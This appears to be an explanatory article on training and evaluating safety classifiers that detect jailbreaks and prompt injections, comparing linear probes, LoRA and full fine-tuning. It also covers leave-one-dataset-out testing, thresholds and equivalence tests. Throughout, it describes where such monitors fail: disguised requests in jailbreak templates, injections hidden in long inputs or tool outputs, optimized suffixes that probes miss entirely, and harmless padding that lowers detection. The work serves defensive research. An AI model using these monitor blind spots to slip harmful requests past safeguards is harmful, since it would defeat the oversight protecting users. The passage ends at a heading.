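# Does parameter-efficient fine-tuning change how safety classifiers generalize to new attacks?

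## Safety classifiers and three ways to train them

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a machine-learning model that labels a language model's prompts or replies as safe or unsafe, or as an attack or not. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their chatbots and agents because models trained to refuse harmful requests still answer some of them. People keep looking for prompts that get past the safeguards (jailbreaks), so a deployed classifier has to detect attacks that were not in its training data.

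Engineers usually build a safety classifier from a pretrained language model, called the backbone, and can train it in three ways. Full fine-tuning retrains every weight in the backbone. A second method leaves the backbone unchanged and trains only a small output layer on top. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of added or selected weights, and its best-known form is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The three methods train very different numbers of weights, but it is much less clear whether they differ in how well the classifier catches attacks unlike those in its training data.

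### Where the classifier sits

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a deployed setup in which smaller AI systems monitor Claude Fable 5's inputs and outputs. When one flags a biology request, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. OpenAI combines several safeguards. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company trains its models to behave safely, adds classifiers that can stop an answer while the model is generating it, and scans certain conversations so that it can block unsafe output in real time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also includes detection after the fact and warns that the system may sometimes flag legitimate work.

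A classifier can check the prompt, the reply, or both together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, call one that checks both an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then scores the reply together with the prompt as each batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) appears. They also chain classifiers, so that one needing little compute screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to one needing more. A false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check, so the first stage's threshold can be loose. In one of their set-ups, about a tenth of all traffic went on to the second stage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses the same kind of cascade, with a very small classifier as the first stage and a language model as the second.

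*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) distinguishes text monitors from activation monitors. A text monitor is a second language model that processes the same text as the deployed one. An activation monitor takes the deployed model's internal vectors as its input, so most of the computation it needs has already been done. Retraining the deployed model's weights to improve an activation monitor would change the product, so the monitor has to use that model as it is. A separate text monitor can be trained with any of the training methods.

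### Encoders, decoders and a common notation

An encoder, one of two common forms of text classifier, processes a whole text at once, and every token can draw on every other. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) trains an encoder that condenses a prompt and its reply into a single vector. Three small linear layers, called classification heads, then turn that vector into three labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply complies, and whether the reply is harmful. One pass through the network produces all three labels.

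A decoder, the kind of language model behind chatbots, writes its output one token at a time. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a decoder with seven billion weights to follow a written instruction that lists the forbidden categories, contains the conversation, and specifies whether to assess the user's messages or the agent's. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories on a second line. The probability of that first word serves as a score. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a later guard with the same design that also records whether a reply is a refusal. This design had become the norm by 2026, when *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) described standard guard models as predictors of a verdict token.

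One formula covers both forms. Let F(x) be the features of an input x, the vector of numbers that the backbone computes for it, and let v be the head, a vector of the same length. The score is

p(x) = σ(v · F(x) + b),

where b is a single offset and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The classifier flags x when p(x) exceeds a threshold. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, set up their analysis in the same way, as a linear head on a feature extractor.

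The decoder also fits because its last layer is linear. That layer holds one vector u for each word in the vocabulary, and the log-odds of "unsafe" against "safe" equal (u_unsafe − u_safe) · F(x). So a decoder that writes its verdict already has a head, which is the difference between two word vectors from pretraining. An engineer can instead add a new v to the features at the last token, and then the decoder works just like an encoder with a head.

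All these systems use transformers, which compute one vector per token at every layer, so the designer has to choose how to get F(x) from those vectors. Encoders often average them across tokens. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses the final-layer vector at the last token of the user's message. Two classifiers on the same backbone can therefore have different features before any training starts.

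### What each method trains

**Linear probe.** Training changes only v and b. The pretrained features stay fixed, so an engineer can compute F(x) once for every training example, store the results and fit v by logistic regression. With the data and regularisation fixed, Fomin's solver returns the same v every time. "Probe" can also mean a somewhat larger classifier on frozen features. Alfano and colleagues built a nonlinear one that keeps a running memory of earlier tokens and has about 350,000 trained weights.

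**Full fine-tuning.** Both v and F change. F starts at its pretrained values, and gradient descent adjusts every weight in the backbone together with the head, so in principle any feature can adapt to the task.

**LoRA.** The backbone's own weights stay frozen, but F changes anyway, because the method adds something to them. Each chosen weight matrix W becomes

W + sBA,

where A and B are thin matrices and s is a fixed scale. Take a W of 1,024 by 1,024 and a rank of 16. A compresses the 1,024 numbers entering the layer to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 1,024. The result, multiplied by s, joins the ordinary output of W. Training adjusts A and B, and also v if the head is new.

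A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so their product BA is zero and training begins from exactly the pretrained features. If both started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for B contains A as a factor and the gradient for A contains B, as *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) notes in explaining the usual recipe. With only B at zero, B changes on the first step and A can change after that.

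Studies define the scale s differently, which matters when comparing them. The original convention is s = a/r, where r is the rank and a is a constant. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, use a/√r, which keeps the gradients from shrinking as the rank grows. With their values of a = 64 and r = 16, s is 16, compared with 4 under the original convention. Studies also differ in which matrices they adapt. Na adds LoRA to the attention layers only, while Alderete and colleagues add it to every linear layer in both the attention and the feed-forward blocks, so "LoRA at rank 16" can give a model quite different amounts of freedom to change.

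A method between the probe and full fine-tuning retrains the last few layers along with the head and freezes the rest, so only the later features adapt. It counts as parameter-efficient if the retrained part is small, although it adds no new weights.

The three methods train very different numbers of weights. A full update of a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix trains 1,048,576 weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general formula for LoRA as r(n_in + n_out) weights, which at rank 16 comes to 16 × 2,048 = 32,768, or about 3 percent of the full update. A linear probe on 1,024 features trains 1,025 weights in total, one per feature plus the offset, however many matrices the backbone has. For whole networks, Alderete and colleagues count 8,114,176 LoRA weights against 396 million in full fine-tuning of the same encoder. Their head includes a 1,024 by 1,024 layer,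 which they train in full under both methods, so the head alone has about a thousand times as many weights as a linear probe.

### Measuring a classifier

Suppose a test contains 100 unsafe inputs and 900 safe ones, and the classifier gives these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe inputs (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Safe inputs (900) | 45 | 855 |

The classifier's recall, the share of unsafe inputs that it flags, is 80 percent. Its false-positive rate, the share of safe inputs that it flags, is 45/900, or 5 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares labeled correctly in each row, which is (80 + 95)/2 = 87.5 percent. Plain accuracy is higher, at 93.5 percent, only because most of the inputs are safe. Alderete and colleagues give a more extreme example from ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, where a classifier that labels every input safe gets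 92.7 percent plain accuracy but 50 percent balanced accuracy, the same as a coin flip.

A false-positive rate of 5 percent is usually a problem in deployment, because almost all traffic is safe. If 100 out of a million requests were unsafe, the classifier above would flag 80 of them and about 50,000 harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38 percent of production traffic, which limited its use. They reduced its successor's flag rate to 0.05 percent. Companies sometimes accept a high rate on purpose. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked, then retrained the classifier on a narrower set of rules and cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent.

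A classifier's false-positive rate depends heavily on which safe inputs are in the test. Over-refusal is the false-positive rate on harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. A classifier can have a low false-positive rate on ordinary chat but a high one on these prompts. A classifier that never flags anything would score perfectly on over-refusal, so Alderete and colleagues pair 15,000 of these harmless prompts with 655 toxic ones.

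Unlike all of these numbers, ROC-AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random unsafe input scores above a random safe one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. If balanced accuracy drops on new data but ROC-AUC holds up, the classifier still ranks inputs well, and a different threshold might fix the problem. If both drop, no threshold will fix it. But ROC-AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no company would use, so a good value can hide poor recall at strict thresholds. Na therefore also measures recall at a fixed, small false-positive rate, which is closer to how an operator would set up the system.

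### What makes an attack new

A test is in-distribution if it uses fresh examples from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if its data comes from another source. Out-of-distribution tests cover at least three situations.

The mildest change is a new dataset that contains the same type of attack, such as requests wrapped in role play, but with different wording, different formatting and perhaps a different definition of unsafe. Fomin tests for this by leaving one dataset at a time out of training, since a classifier can otherwise learn to recognise which dataset an example came from.

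A new attack family uses a different technique from the attacks in the training data. Fomin sorts malicious inputs into harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions that hijack a model, sometimes from inside an email or web page that it processes) and attempts to extract hidden system information. These categories can be divided further, for example by treating role play as its own family. For a classifier trained on role play, instructions hidden in a document are a new family. Such a test nearly always uses a new dataset as well, so a drop in accuracy does not by itself show whether the new family or the new dataset caused it.

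In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises an attack against a particular classifier until it gets through, though the technique itself can be old. These attacks are hard to defend against because the attacker searches for the classifier's errors, so average performance on a fixed test set gives little assurance. Red-teamers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the systems of Cunningham and colleagues in this way. Replaying recorded attacks is a weaker test. Alfano and colleagues replay attacks that the testing company Gray Swan had adapted to the underlying language model, so the attacks were not revised in response to the classifier.

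### Two opposed predictions

Leaving the features unchanged could plausibly help a classifier catch new attacks, because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than any collection of attacks, including ciphers, fiction, code and dozens of languages. F may therefore already represent a new attack much as it represents known ones, in which case a head fitted to the known ones would catch it. Fine-tuning can undermine this through feature distortion. It changes the features in the directions that the training data cover but not in others, so the head may no longer suit inputs unlike the training data. On this view, the probe should do slightly worse than fine-tuning on familiar attacks but better on unfamiliar ones.

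The opposite argument is that the pretrained features may lack the signal needed to detect a new attack. A backbone is trained to predict text, and that objective doesn't ensure that a linear head can easily pick out "this document contains an instruction aimed at the assistant". If no v separates the new attacks from harmless inputs on the pretrained F, a probe cannot detect them reliably, however much data it is trained on. Training F could create the missing feature, which might then help detect attacks beyond the training set.

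Whether probing generalizes to new attacks depends largely on whether a single v works on the pretrained features for both old and new attacks. Kumar and colleagues assume something close to this when they call pretrained features "good", and their argument for probing depends on it. Training also has to find such a v. Even with F frozen, many heads may fit the training data equally well, and some of them will rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with harm or attack.

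The prediction is even harder for LoRA, which changes F and so can distort features or build missing ones. The rank limits how many directions the update to each matrix can use, but not how far the update goes in those directions, which depends on the scale, the learning rate and the length of training. LoRA's effects are therefore not necessarily milder than those of full fine-tuning.

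## Building a test from attacks the classifier has not seen

Training a classifier on a random majority of the labeled examples and testing it on the rest is the usual method, but a poor way to judge how it will handle new attacks. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, fully fine-tuned a small encoder on synthetic prompts and tested the same configuration on two sets. On the first, a random tenth of the training pool, it labeled every prompt correctly. In the second, most of the attacks were of types left out of training: encoded text, instructions split across variables, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy on that set was 75.5 percent, compared with 66 percent for flagging every prompt.

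The random split was easy because Akhi built the prompts from shared templates. About 70 percent of the randomly chosen test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. A probe, a LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned model could all score close to 100 percent on this test, so it could not show which generalizes best to new attacks.

A test of new attacks can also mislead. When Akhi added 24 encoded and split attacks to the training data, accuracy on a mix of harmless prompts and the remaining attacks of those types rose from 66.7 to 96.5 percent. But on a separate set of harmless encoded prompts, the false-positive rate rose from 8 to about 91 percent, because the classifier was now flagging the encoding itself. This problem shows up only when the test includes harmless examples written in the same unusual form as the attacks.

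### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Fomin applied a stricter test to 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47 percent of them malicious. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract secrets, along with ordinary emails and instructions. Two of them use the same password-extraction set-up, so Fomin merged them, which left 17. The procedure, called leave-one-dataset-out testing, is simple:

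1. Set one dataset aside completely, including any harmless prompts in it.
2. Train a new classifier on the other 16.
3. Use it to score every prompt in the dataset that was set aside.
4. Put that dataset back and repeat with the next one, until each has served as the test set once.

Fomin trained linear probes on features from several language models. With Llama-3.1-8B, the ROC-AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which splits the prompts at random, and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing. A harmless prompt therefore outscored a malicious one in 88 of every 1,000 pairs, up from 4. All four models in the main comparison scored above 0.99 in cross-validation, and their scores fell in leave-one-dataset-out testing by between 8.0 points (Gemma-3-27B) and 16.5 points (Qwen-3.5-2B).

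The averages combine very different results across datasets. On one mixed dataset, accuracy fell from 97.9 to 96.7 percent when the training data excluded examples from the same source. On another, it fell from 94.5 to 69.1 percent. Results also depended on the backbone. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9 percent of the injections in InjecAgent, which are hidden in the output of an agent's tools, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

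The headline gap probably overstates how much the ranking got worse. ROC-AUC needs both malicious and harmless examples, but 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one kind, so Fomin pooled the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers. If one classifier gives generally higher scores than the others, the pooled figure counts that difference as a ranking error. The Gemma and Qwen results are also biased in the other direction. They are somewhat optimistic because Fomin chose the layer by its leave-one-dataset-out accuracy. Neither problem accounts for a 25-point drop in accuracy on a single dataset.

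### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

One likely reason for the gap is that a prompt's source is easy to recognise. Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1 percent of the time using the probe's features, compared with 5.6 percent for the baseline. If a dataset contains only attacks, recognising the dataset is enough to get the label right.

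To look for such shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the features into a much longer vector with only a few active entries, each ideally standing for one recognisable concept. The dataset classifier was right 96.6 percent of the time when given this vector. Fomin then trained the safety classifier on the same vector, with all the datasets and with each one left out in turn, and compared the weights of each entry. An entry counted as a shortcut if leaving out any single dataset cut its weight to half or less, or reversed its sign. By this measure, 28 percent of the 50 most heavily weighted entries were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, and 44 percent for Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and other reasonable choices give 14 to 56 percent for the Llama model.

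Removing the shortcut entries barely helped. It changed ROC-AUC by only 0.1 point on the Llama model, because other entries carried much the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, but none closed the gap. Training against an adversary that predicts which dataset an example came from added 0.4 points. Reweighting datasets or attack categories lost 0.5 to 1 point, and balancing the classes changed almost nothing. Zeroing the shortcut entries on the Gemma model added 0.7 points.

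The most informative attempt removed the 16 directions in feature space that best identified the dataset. This lowered performance by 1.75 points overall, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Results varied widely between datasets, rising 21.4 points on a set of email injections and falling 34.4 points on InjecAgent. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack. Fine-tuning might separate the two, or it might make the classifier rely even more on which dataset an example came from. Fomin's own classifiers all used frozen features, so the study doesn't show which would happen.

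Fomin compared the probe with Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, and with Llama-3.1-8B prompted to act as a judge. For each comparison, Fomin set the threshold so that the probe flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the other model. The table gives the percentage of attacks caught.

| | False-positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
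| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 100.0 |
| Probe | 0.4 | 45.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 11.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0 | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | 15.2 |
| Probe | 3.0 | 63.9 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| Llama as judge | 4.4 | 85.8 | 60.0 | 7.1 | 31.8 |
| Probe | 4.4 | 67.0 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.4 |

At a false-positive rate of 3 percent, the probe caught more than twice as many indirect injections as Llama Guard but far fewer harmful requests. At 0.4 percent, Prompt Guard did much better than the probe on everything except harmful requests. These results are weak evidence about training methods, because the guards also differ from the probe in backbone, training data and purpose.

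### Holding out whole categories

Leaving out one dataset may still leave a similar one in training. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, are both collections of harmful requests, and a classifier tested on one has usually trained on the other. Fomin therefore repeated the test with whole categories left out. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1 to 44.6 percent, which means much of the earlier accuracy had depended on the related dataset. Accuracy on jailbreaks and indirect injections fell only about one percentage point further.

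Testing by category better approximates a new attack family, but it gives only a few results and can hide variation inside each category. When one dataset was left out at a time, the probe caught 90.8 percent of AdvBench but only 42.8 percent of HarmBench. It makes sense to run both tests.

The harmless test prompts, like the attacks, need to come from sources left out of training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a mean recall of 99.98 percent on attack families left out of training, with no false positives. In that test, however, the harmless prompts for training and testing came from a single pool. A detector could do well by learning to recognize that pool and flagging everything else, which a new source of harmless prompts would rule out.

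Searching for duplicates before splitting the data is also worthwhile. Alderete and colleagues found that 219 of the 1,964 test prompts in a widely used safety dataset also appeared in its training set, 34 of them with a different label. About a third of the prompts in a separate jailbreak collection were also in that training set.

### False alarms and thresholds

Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of attacks, has a false-positive rate of 5 percent, and is run on 10,000 prompts, 100 of which are attacks. It flags 90 of the attacks and 495 of the 9,900 harmless prompts, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15 percent, are real. If the false-positive rate fell to 1 percent and recall stayed at 90 percent, there would be 99 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms would be real.

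A useful comparison of training methods reports recall for each attack family at a fixed, low false-positive rate. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use a language model's internal signals, one of them a linear probe, against twelve families of jailbreaks. The best combination of detector and model reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.962, but with thresholds set for a 1 percent false-positive rate, no combination caught more than 41.6 percent of attacks on average. Averages across families can also mislead. At a 5 percent false-positive rate, the probe on Llama-3 had an average recall of 68.3 percent but caught none of the attacks in a family that appends an optimized string of characters to the request.

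To set the false positive rate at 5 percent, the engineer scores harmless prompts that were not used in training and places the threshold so that only the top 5 percent exceed it. This requires no attacks and no labels from the test set. Each classifier needs its own threshold, because two classifiers can rank prompts equally well while one gives higher scores throughout, so comparing them at the default of 0.5 can be misleading. In Fomin's data, the best threshold for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, but finding those values required the test labels.

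This rule exceeds its 5 percent target for false positives about half the time, because the threshold is only estimated from a sample. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets, and only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true false-positive rate below 5 percent. They recommend a slightly higher threshold, calculated from the number of harmless examples.

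The most cautious choice is to use the highest of n harmless scores as the threshold. The true false-positive rate can then exceed a target α only if all n scores happen to fall in the lower 1 − α of the distribution, which has probability (1 − α)^n. To keep that probability below δ, the engineer needs

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

At 95 percent confidence, a 5 percent target requires at least 59 harmless examples, a 1 percent target 299, and a 0.1 percent target 2,995. With more examples, the threshold can be less extreme. Given 1,000 examples and a 5 percent target, the method of Tong and colleagues allows 38 to score above the threshold, while the simple rule would allow 50.

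The calculation holds only if future harmless prompts resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and often they don't. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5 percent false-positive rate on 200 curated instructions, then applied them to real user prompts. The linear probe flagged between 12 and 20 percent of these, depending on the language model. Setting the thresholds on other real user prompts brought the rate back to roughly 3 to 5 percent, but cut the probe's average recall from 95.4 to 70.5 percent on Llama-2 and from 76.5 to 40.3 percent on Vicuna. Recall figures therefore aren't comparable between a study that sets thresholds on curated prompts and one that sets them on real traffic.

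### Comparing training methods fairly

Many published comparisons don't control enough variables to isolate the effect of the training method. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) reviewed 64 papers that introduced parameter-efficient methods. Nearly all documented using the same starting model and data for at least one main comparison, but only 25 established every condition the reviewers checked, such as which layers each method adapted. Only nine reported training both methods repeatedly and gave the resulting uncertainty.

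The probe, the LoRA model and the fully fine-tuned model should at least share a backbone, training examples and test items. Alderete and colleagues also used the same order of training batches and the same starting values for any new weights in runs with the same seed. They assigned runs to machines by seed, so that no method depended on one machine.

Each method also needs an equally thorough search for its settings. LoRA usually works best at a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both would put one of them at a disadvantage. Alderete and colleagues tried six learning rates for each method on their encoder, with five seeds per rate, and chose between them using validation data. Li and colleagues found only seven papers in their review that had clearly chosen from at least three learning rates for each method using separate validation data. A probe fitted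 by a standard solver has no learning rate, but an engineer can try the same number of regularisation strengths for it instead.

Choosing validation data is harder when the aim is to detect new attacks. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) describes three options: fresh examples from the training sources, each training source in turn while training on the others, or data from the test source. Validating on the test source leaks information that the method would not have in deployment. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that this leak can inflate results more when there is only one test source, and recommends using several. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) avoids the leak by not using its outside data for feature design, training, model selection or threshold setting.

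Such leaks have changed conclusions before. Earlier studies often used the same data to decide when to stop training and to report the result. When *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2022) used separate data for each, parameter-efficient methods no longer consistently matched full fine-tuning.

Fresh examples from the training sources are a weak guide to how safety classifiers handle new attacks, since Fomin's probes all scored above 0.99 on them. Holding out whole training datasets is more useful. With 17 datasets, each is held out in turn for testing, and each of the remaining 16 is held out in turn for validation. Comparing six settings this way takes 17 × 16 × 6 = 1,632 training runs, which is manageable for a probe but unrealistic for full fine-tuning. Sorting the datasets into five groups and holding out a group at a time cuts the number to 5 × 4 × 6 = 120.

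After choosing the settings, the engineer trains each method with several seeds, because chance can shift the results by a few points. A probe with a deterministic solver produces the same result with every seed, so measuring its variation requires resampling the training data.

### Testing whether two methods are equivalent

Suppose LoRA and full fine-tuning end up half a point apart. An ordinary significance test can't show that they perform equally well. If it finds no significant difference, the methods may be close, or there may have been too few runs to tell. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains how to test for a negligible difference directly:

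1. Before training anything, choose a margin, which is the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Say it is 2 points of recall.
2. Train both methods with several seeds and subtract one average from the other.
3. Calculate a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference.
4. If the whole interval lies between −2 and +2, treat the methods as equivalent. If it lies entirely beyond one of those limits, they are not equivalent. If it crosses a limit, the result is inconclusive.

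The interval is 90 percent because the procedure combines two tests at the 5 percent level, one against a difference of −2 or less and the other against a difference of +2 or more.

In an invented example, two methods differ by 0.6 points, and each method's results have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds. With ten seeds per method, the interval for the difference runs from about −0.6 to 1.8, so the methods are equivalent at a margin of 2 points. With three seeds per method, the interval runs from about −2.0 to 3.2, which extends beyond that margin, so the result is inconclusive.

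Fixing the margin in advance prevents researchers from choosing one that gives the answer they want. In one comparison by Alderete and colleagues, with 15 seeds per method, the interval ran from 1.17 to 2.95 points. That was inconclusive at their planned margin of 2, but it would have counted as "not equivalent" at 1 and "equivalent" at 3. Lakens also points out that a difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin, in which case it is real but too small to matter.

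More seeds narrow the interval but don't add new attacks. If the test contains only two unfamiliar attack families, even 100 seeds can only show how the methods compare on those two. Reporting the difference between methods for each left-out dataset lets readers see whether one method is ahead on most of them or leads only because of a single dataset.

### Adaptive attacks

None of these tests measures resistance to attackers who adapt to the classifier. Fomin says so explicitly, and Tehabsim and colleagues also exclude such attackers from their study. If a classifier catches 90 percent of attempts and each attempt has an independent chance of success, an attacker with 20 tries has a 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent, chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may need fewer tries. Two training methods could therefore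 be equivalent on datasets left out of training and still differ in how long their classifiers withstand someone searching for mistakes. Measuring that requires a separate test in which attackers get the same time and access for each classifier.

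## Training a probe on frozen features and finding its shortcuts

A linear probe has few trained weights, and fitting one is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. An engineer still has to choose the layer, the tokens, how to combine them, the regularisation and the threshold. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which introduced the method, notes that a probe measures only how well a linear boundary separates the classes at a given layer.

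### Layer

Accuracy on familiar data helps little in choosing a layer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on features from the first, middle and last layers of three models. All the classifiers were at least 94 percent accurate on fresh examples from the training sources. On AdvBench, which was not in the training data, the Llama-3.1-8B classifier caught 23 percent of harmful requests using the first layer, 32 percent using the middle layer and 42 percent using the last. For the other two models, the middle layer did best.

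Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, had the same difficulty choosing a layer, because their probes scored almost perfectly at most layers on held-out training data. Among the layers within 0.005 of the best score, they took the one closest to the middle of the network. On new applications, this was the best layer for three of their six models, but its ROC-AUC was 0.04 below the best layer's for two models and 0.08 below for the sixth. Cunningham and colleagues can avoid the choice by using all layers at once, and the fewer layers their probes used, the worse they did against recorded jailbreaks.

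### Token position

In a decoder, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt, which makes it a good input for a probe on ordinary prompts. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), a detector on Llama-8B had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 86.3 with the last token and 84.1 with the average over all tokens. Adding 200 harmless tokens to the end of jailbreak prompts reduced the last-token score to 81.5.

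Disguising the request reduces detection more. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested final-token probes trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts. The probes caught about 95 percent of new harmful requests in plain form, but when the same requests were wrapped in jailbreak templates, they caught 72 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, 87 percent on Mistral-7B and 64 percent on OLMo3-7B. A lower threshold would catch more, but the probes already flagged 23 to 36 percent of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful.

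Training more weights didn't reliably improve detection either. Doda's probes first compress the features to 64 numbers. Increasing this to 1,024 raised detection to 78 percent on Llama, lowered it to 56 percent on OLMo3, and made almost no difference on Mistral.

Doda then applied the same probes to earlier tokens. The original request could be located inside the template in 87 of the 250 jailbreaks missed on Llama, and in all 87 the probe gave a high score somewhere within the request. Doda concludes that the evidence of harm is visible earlier and then fades. The high scores only weakly support this conclusion, because harmless XSTest prompts also contained tokens with very high scores. Flagging a prompt whenever any token scored high caught every jailbreak but also flagged every XSTest prompt.

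The probes had never been trained on those earlier tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that directions fitted at the last token similarly did worse in all six comparisons when the highest score over all tokens was used instead.

Doda's final experiment is more convincing. It fits one statistical model to the sequences of token vectors in plain harmful prompts and another to those in harmless prompts, then checks under which model a new prompt is more likely. This method caught 97 to 98 percent of the disguised requests and flagged 6 to 15 percent of XSTest. The frozen features therefore contained information that separated the two groups, but the final-token probe missed much of it.

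An engineer can also add text to the input before applying the probe. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) follows the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input, takes the features at the instruction's last token, and then discards the instruction so that it doesn't affect the reply. On datasets left out of training, this raised average ROC-AUC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen, where scores were already high. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", but an irrelevant sentence had no effect on Llama. The instruction makes the frozen backbone compute more useful features.

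### Pooling over tokens

A probe can also score every token and combine the scores. With mean pooling, the prompt's score is the average of the token scores s₁, …, sₙ. For a linear probe, this is the same as averaging the vectors first. A moving average instead gives more weight to recent tokens:

e_j = 0.5 s_j + 0.5 e_(j−1),

starting from e₀ = 0, and the prompt's score is the highest e_j reached.

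Suppose a document of 10,000 tokens contains an attack of 50 tokens. Each attack token scores 4, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. The mean score is (50 × 4 − 9,950)/10,000 = −0.975, so the probe misses the attack. The moving average rises to nearly 4 within a few tokens of the attack and catches it. But a single harmless token with a score of 4 would lift the moving average to 1.5, above the threshold, and a longer document is more likely to contain one.

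Both problems appear in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The harmless long prompts in its tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Pooling | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long inputs missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as narratives missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
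|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 13.6 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
| Attention in short windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 1.2 |

Attention pooling learns how much weight to give each token. The last method applies it to ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result. It handles long inputs well without any long training examples. Training ordinary attention pooling on long inputs also worked, but took 22 times the resources. Both attention methods include a small nonlinear network, so they differ from the linear probes in more than pooling.

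No method in the table was best throughout. The moving average caught most of the narratives, but it also flagged 75 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention, which learns how to weight tokens, did consistently worse than mean pooling in one set-up with unbalanced classes, possibly because there were too few harmful examples to learn which tokens mattered.

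### Regularisation

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fit their probes by minimising

½‖v‖² + C × (total loss on the training examples),

so a smaller C means a stronger penalty on large weights. They fit each probe on 3,200 prompts, while a model such as Mistral-7B has 4,096 features per token. With more features than examples, many different heads can usually fit the training labels perfectly, and the penalty decides between them. Shire and Kim tried eight values of C, and held-out data favoured 0.001 or 0.003 for every model. The default in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, is 1, which is a far weaker penalty.

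Very simple probes can perform well. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) moved probes from one language model to another and found that mean-shift probes, which have no settings to tune, did at least as well as tuned logistic regression. But no penalty on a probe's weights can separate shortcuts from signs of an attack, because it favours any cue that the features express strongly enough for small weights to pick up.

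### Threshold

The threshold depends on which errors matter most. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* minimises a weighted average of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks and 25 times as much as false alarms on harmless security questions. The validation prompts were all short, which may partly explain why the moving average flagged so many harmless long prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) recommends recalibrating thresholds on each new dataset. Its probes failed mainly on harmless prompts that sound harmful.

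### When the model under the probe changes

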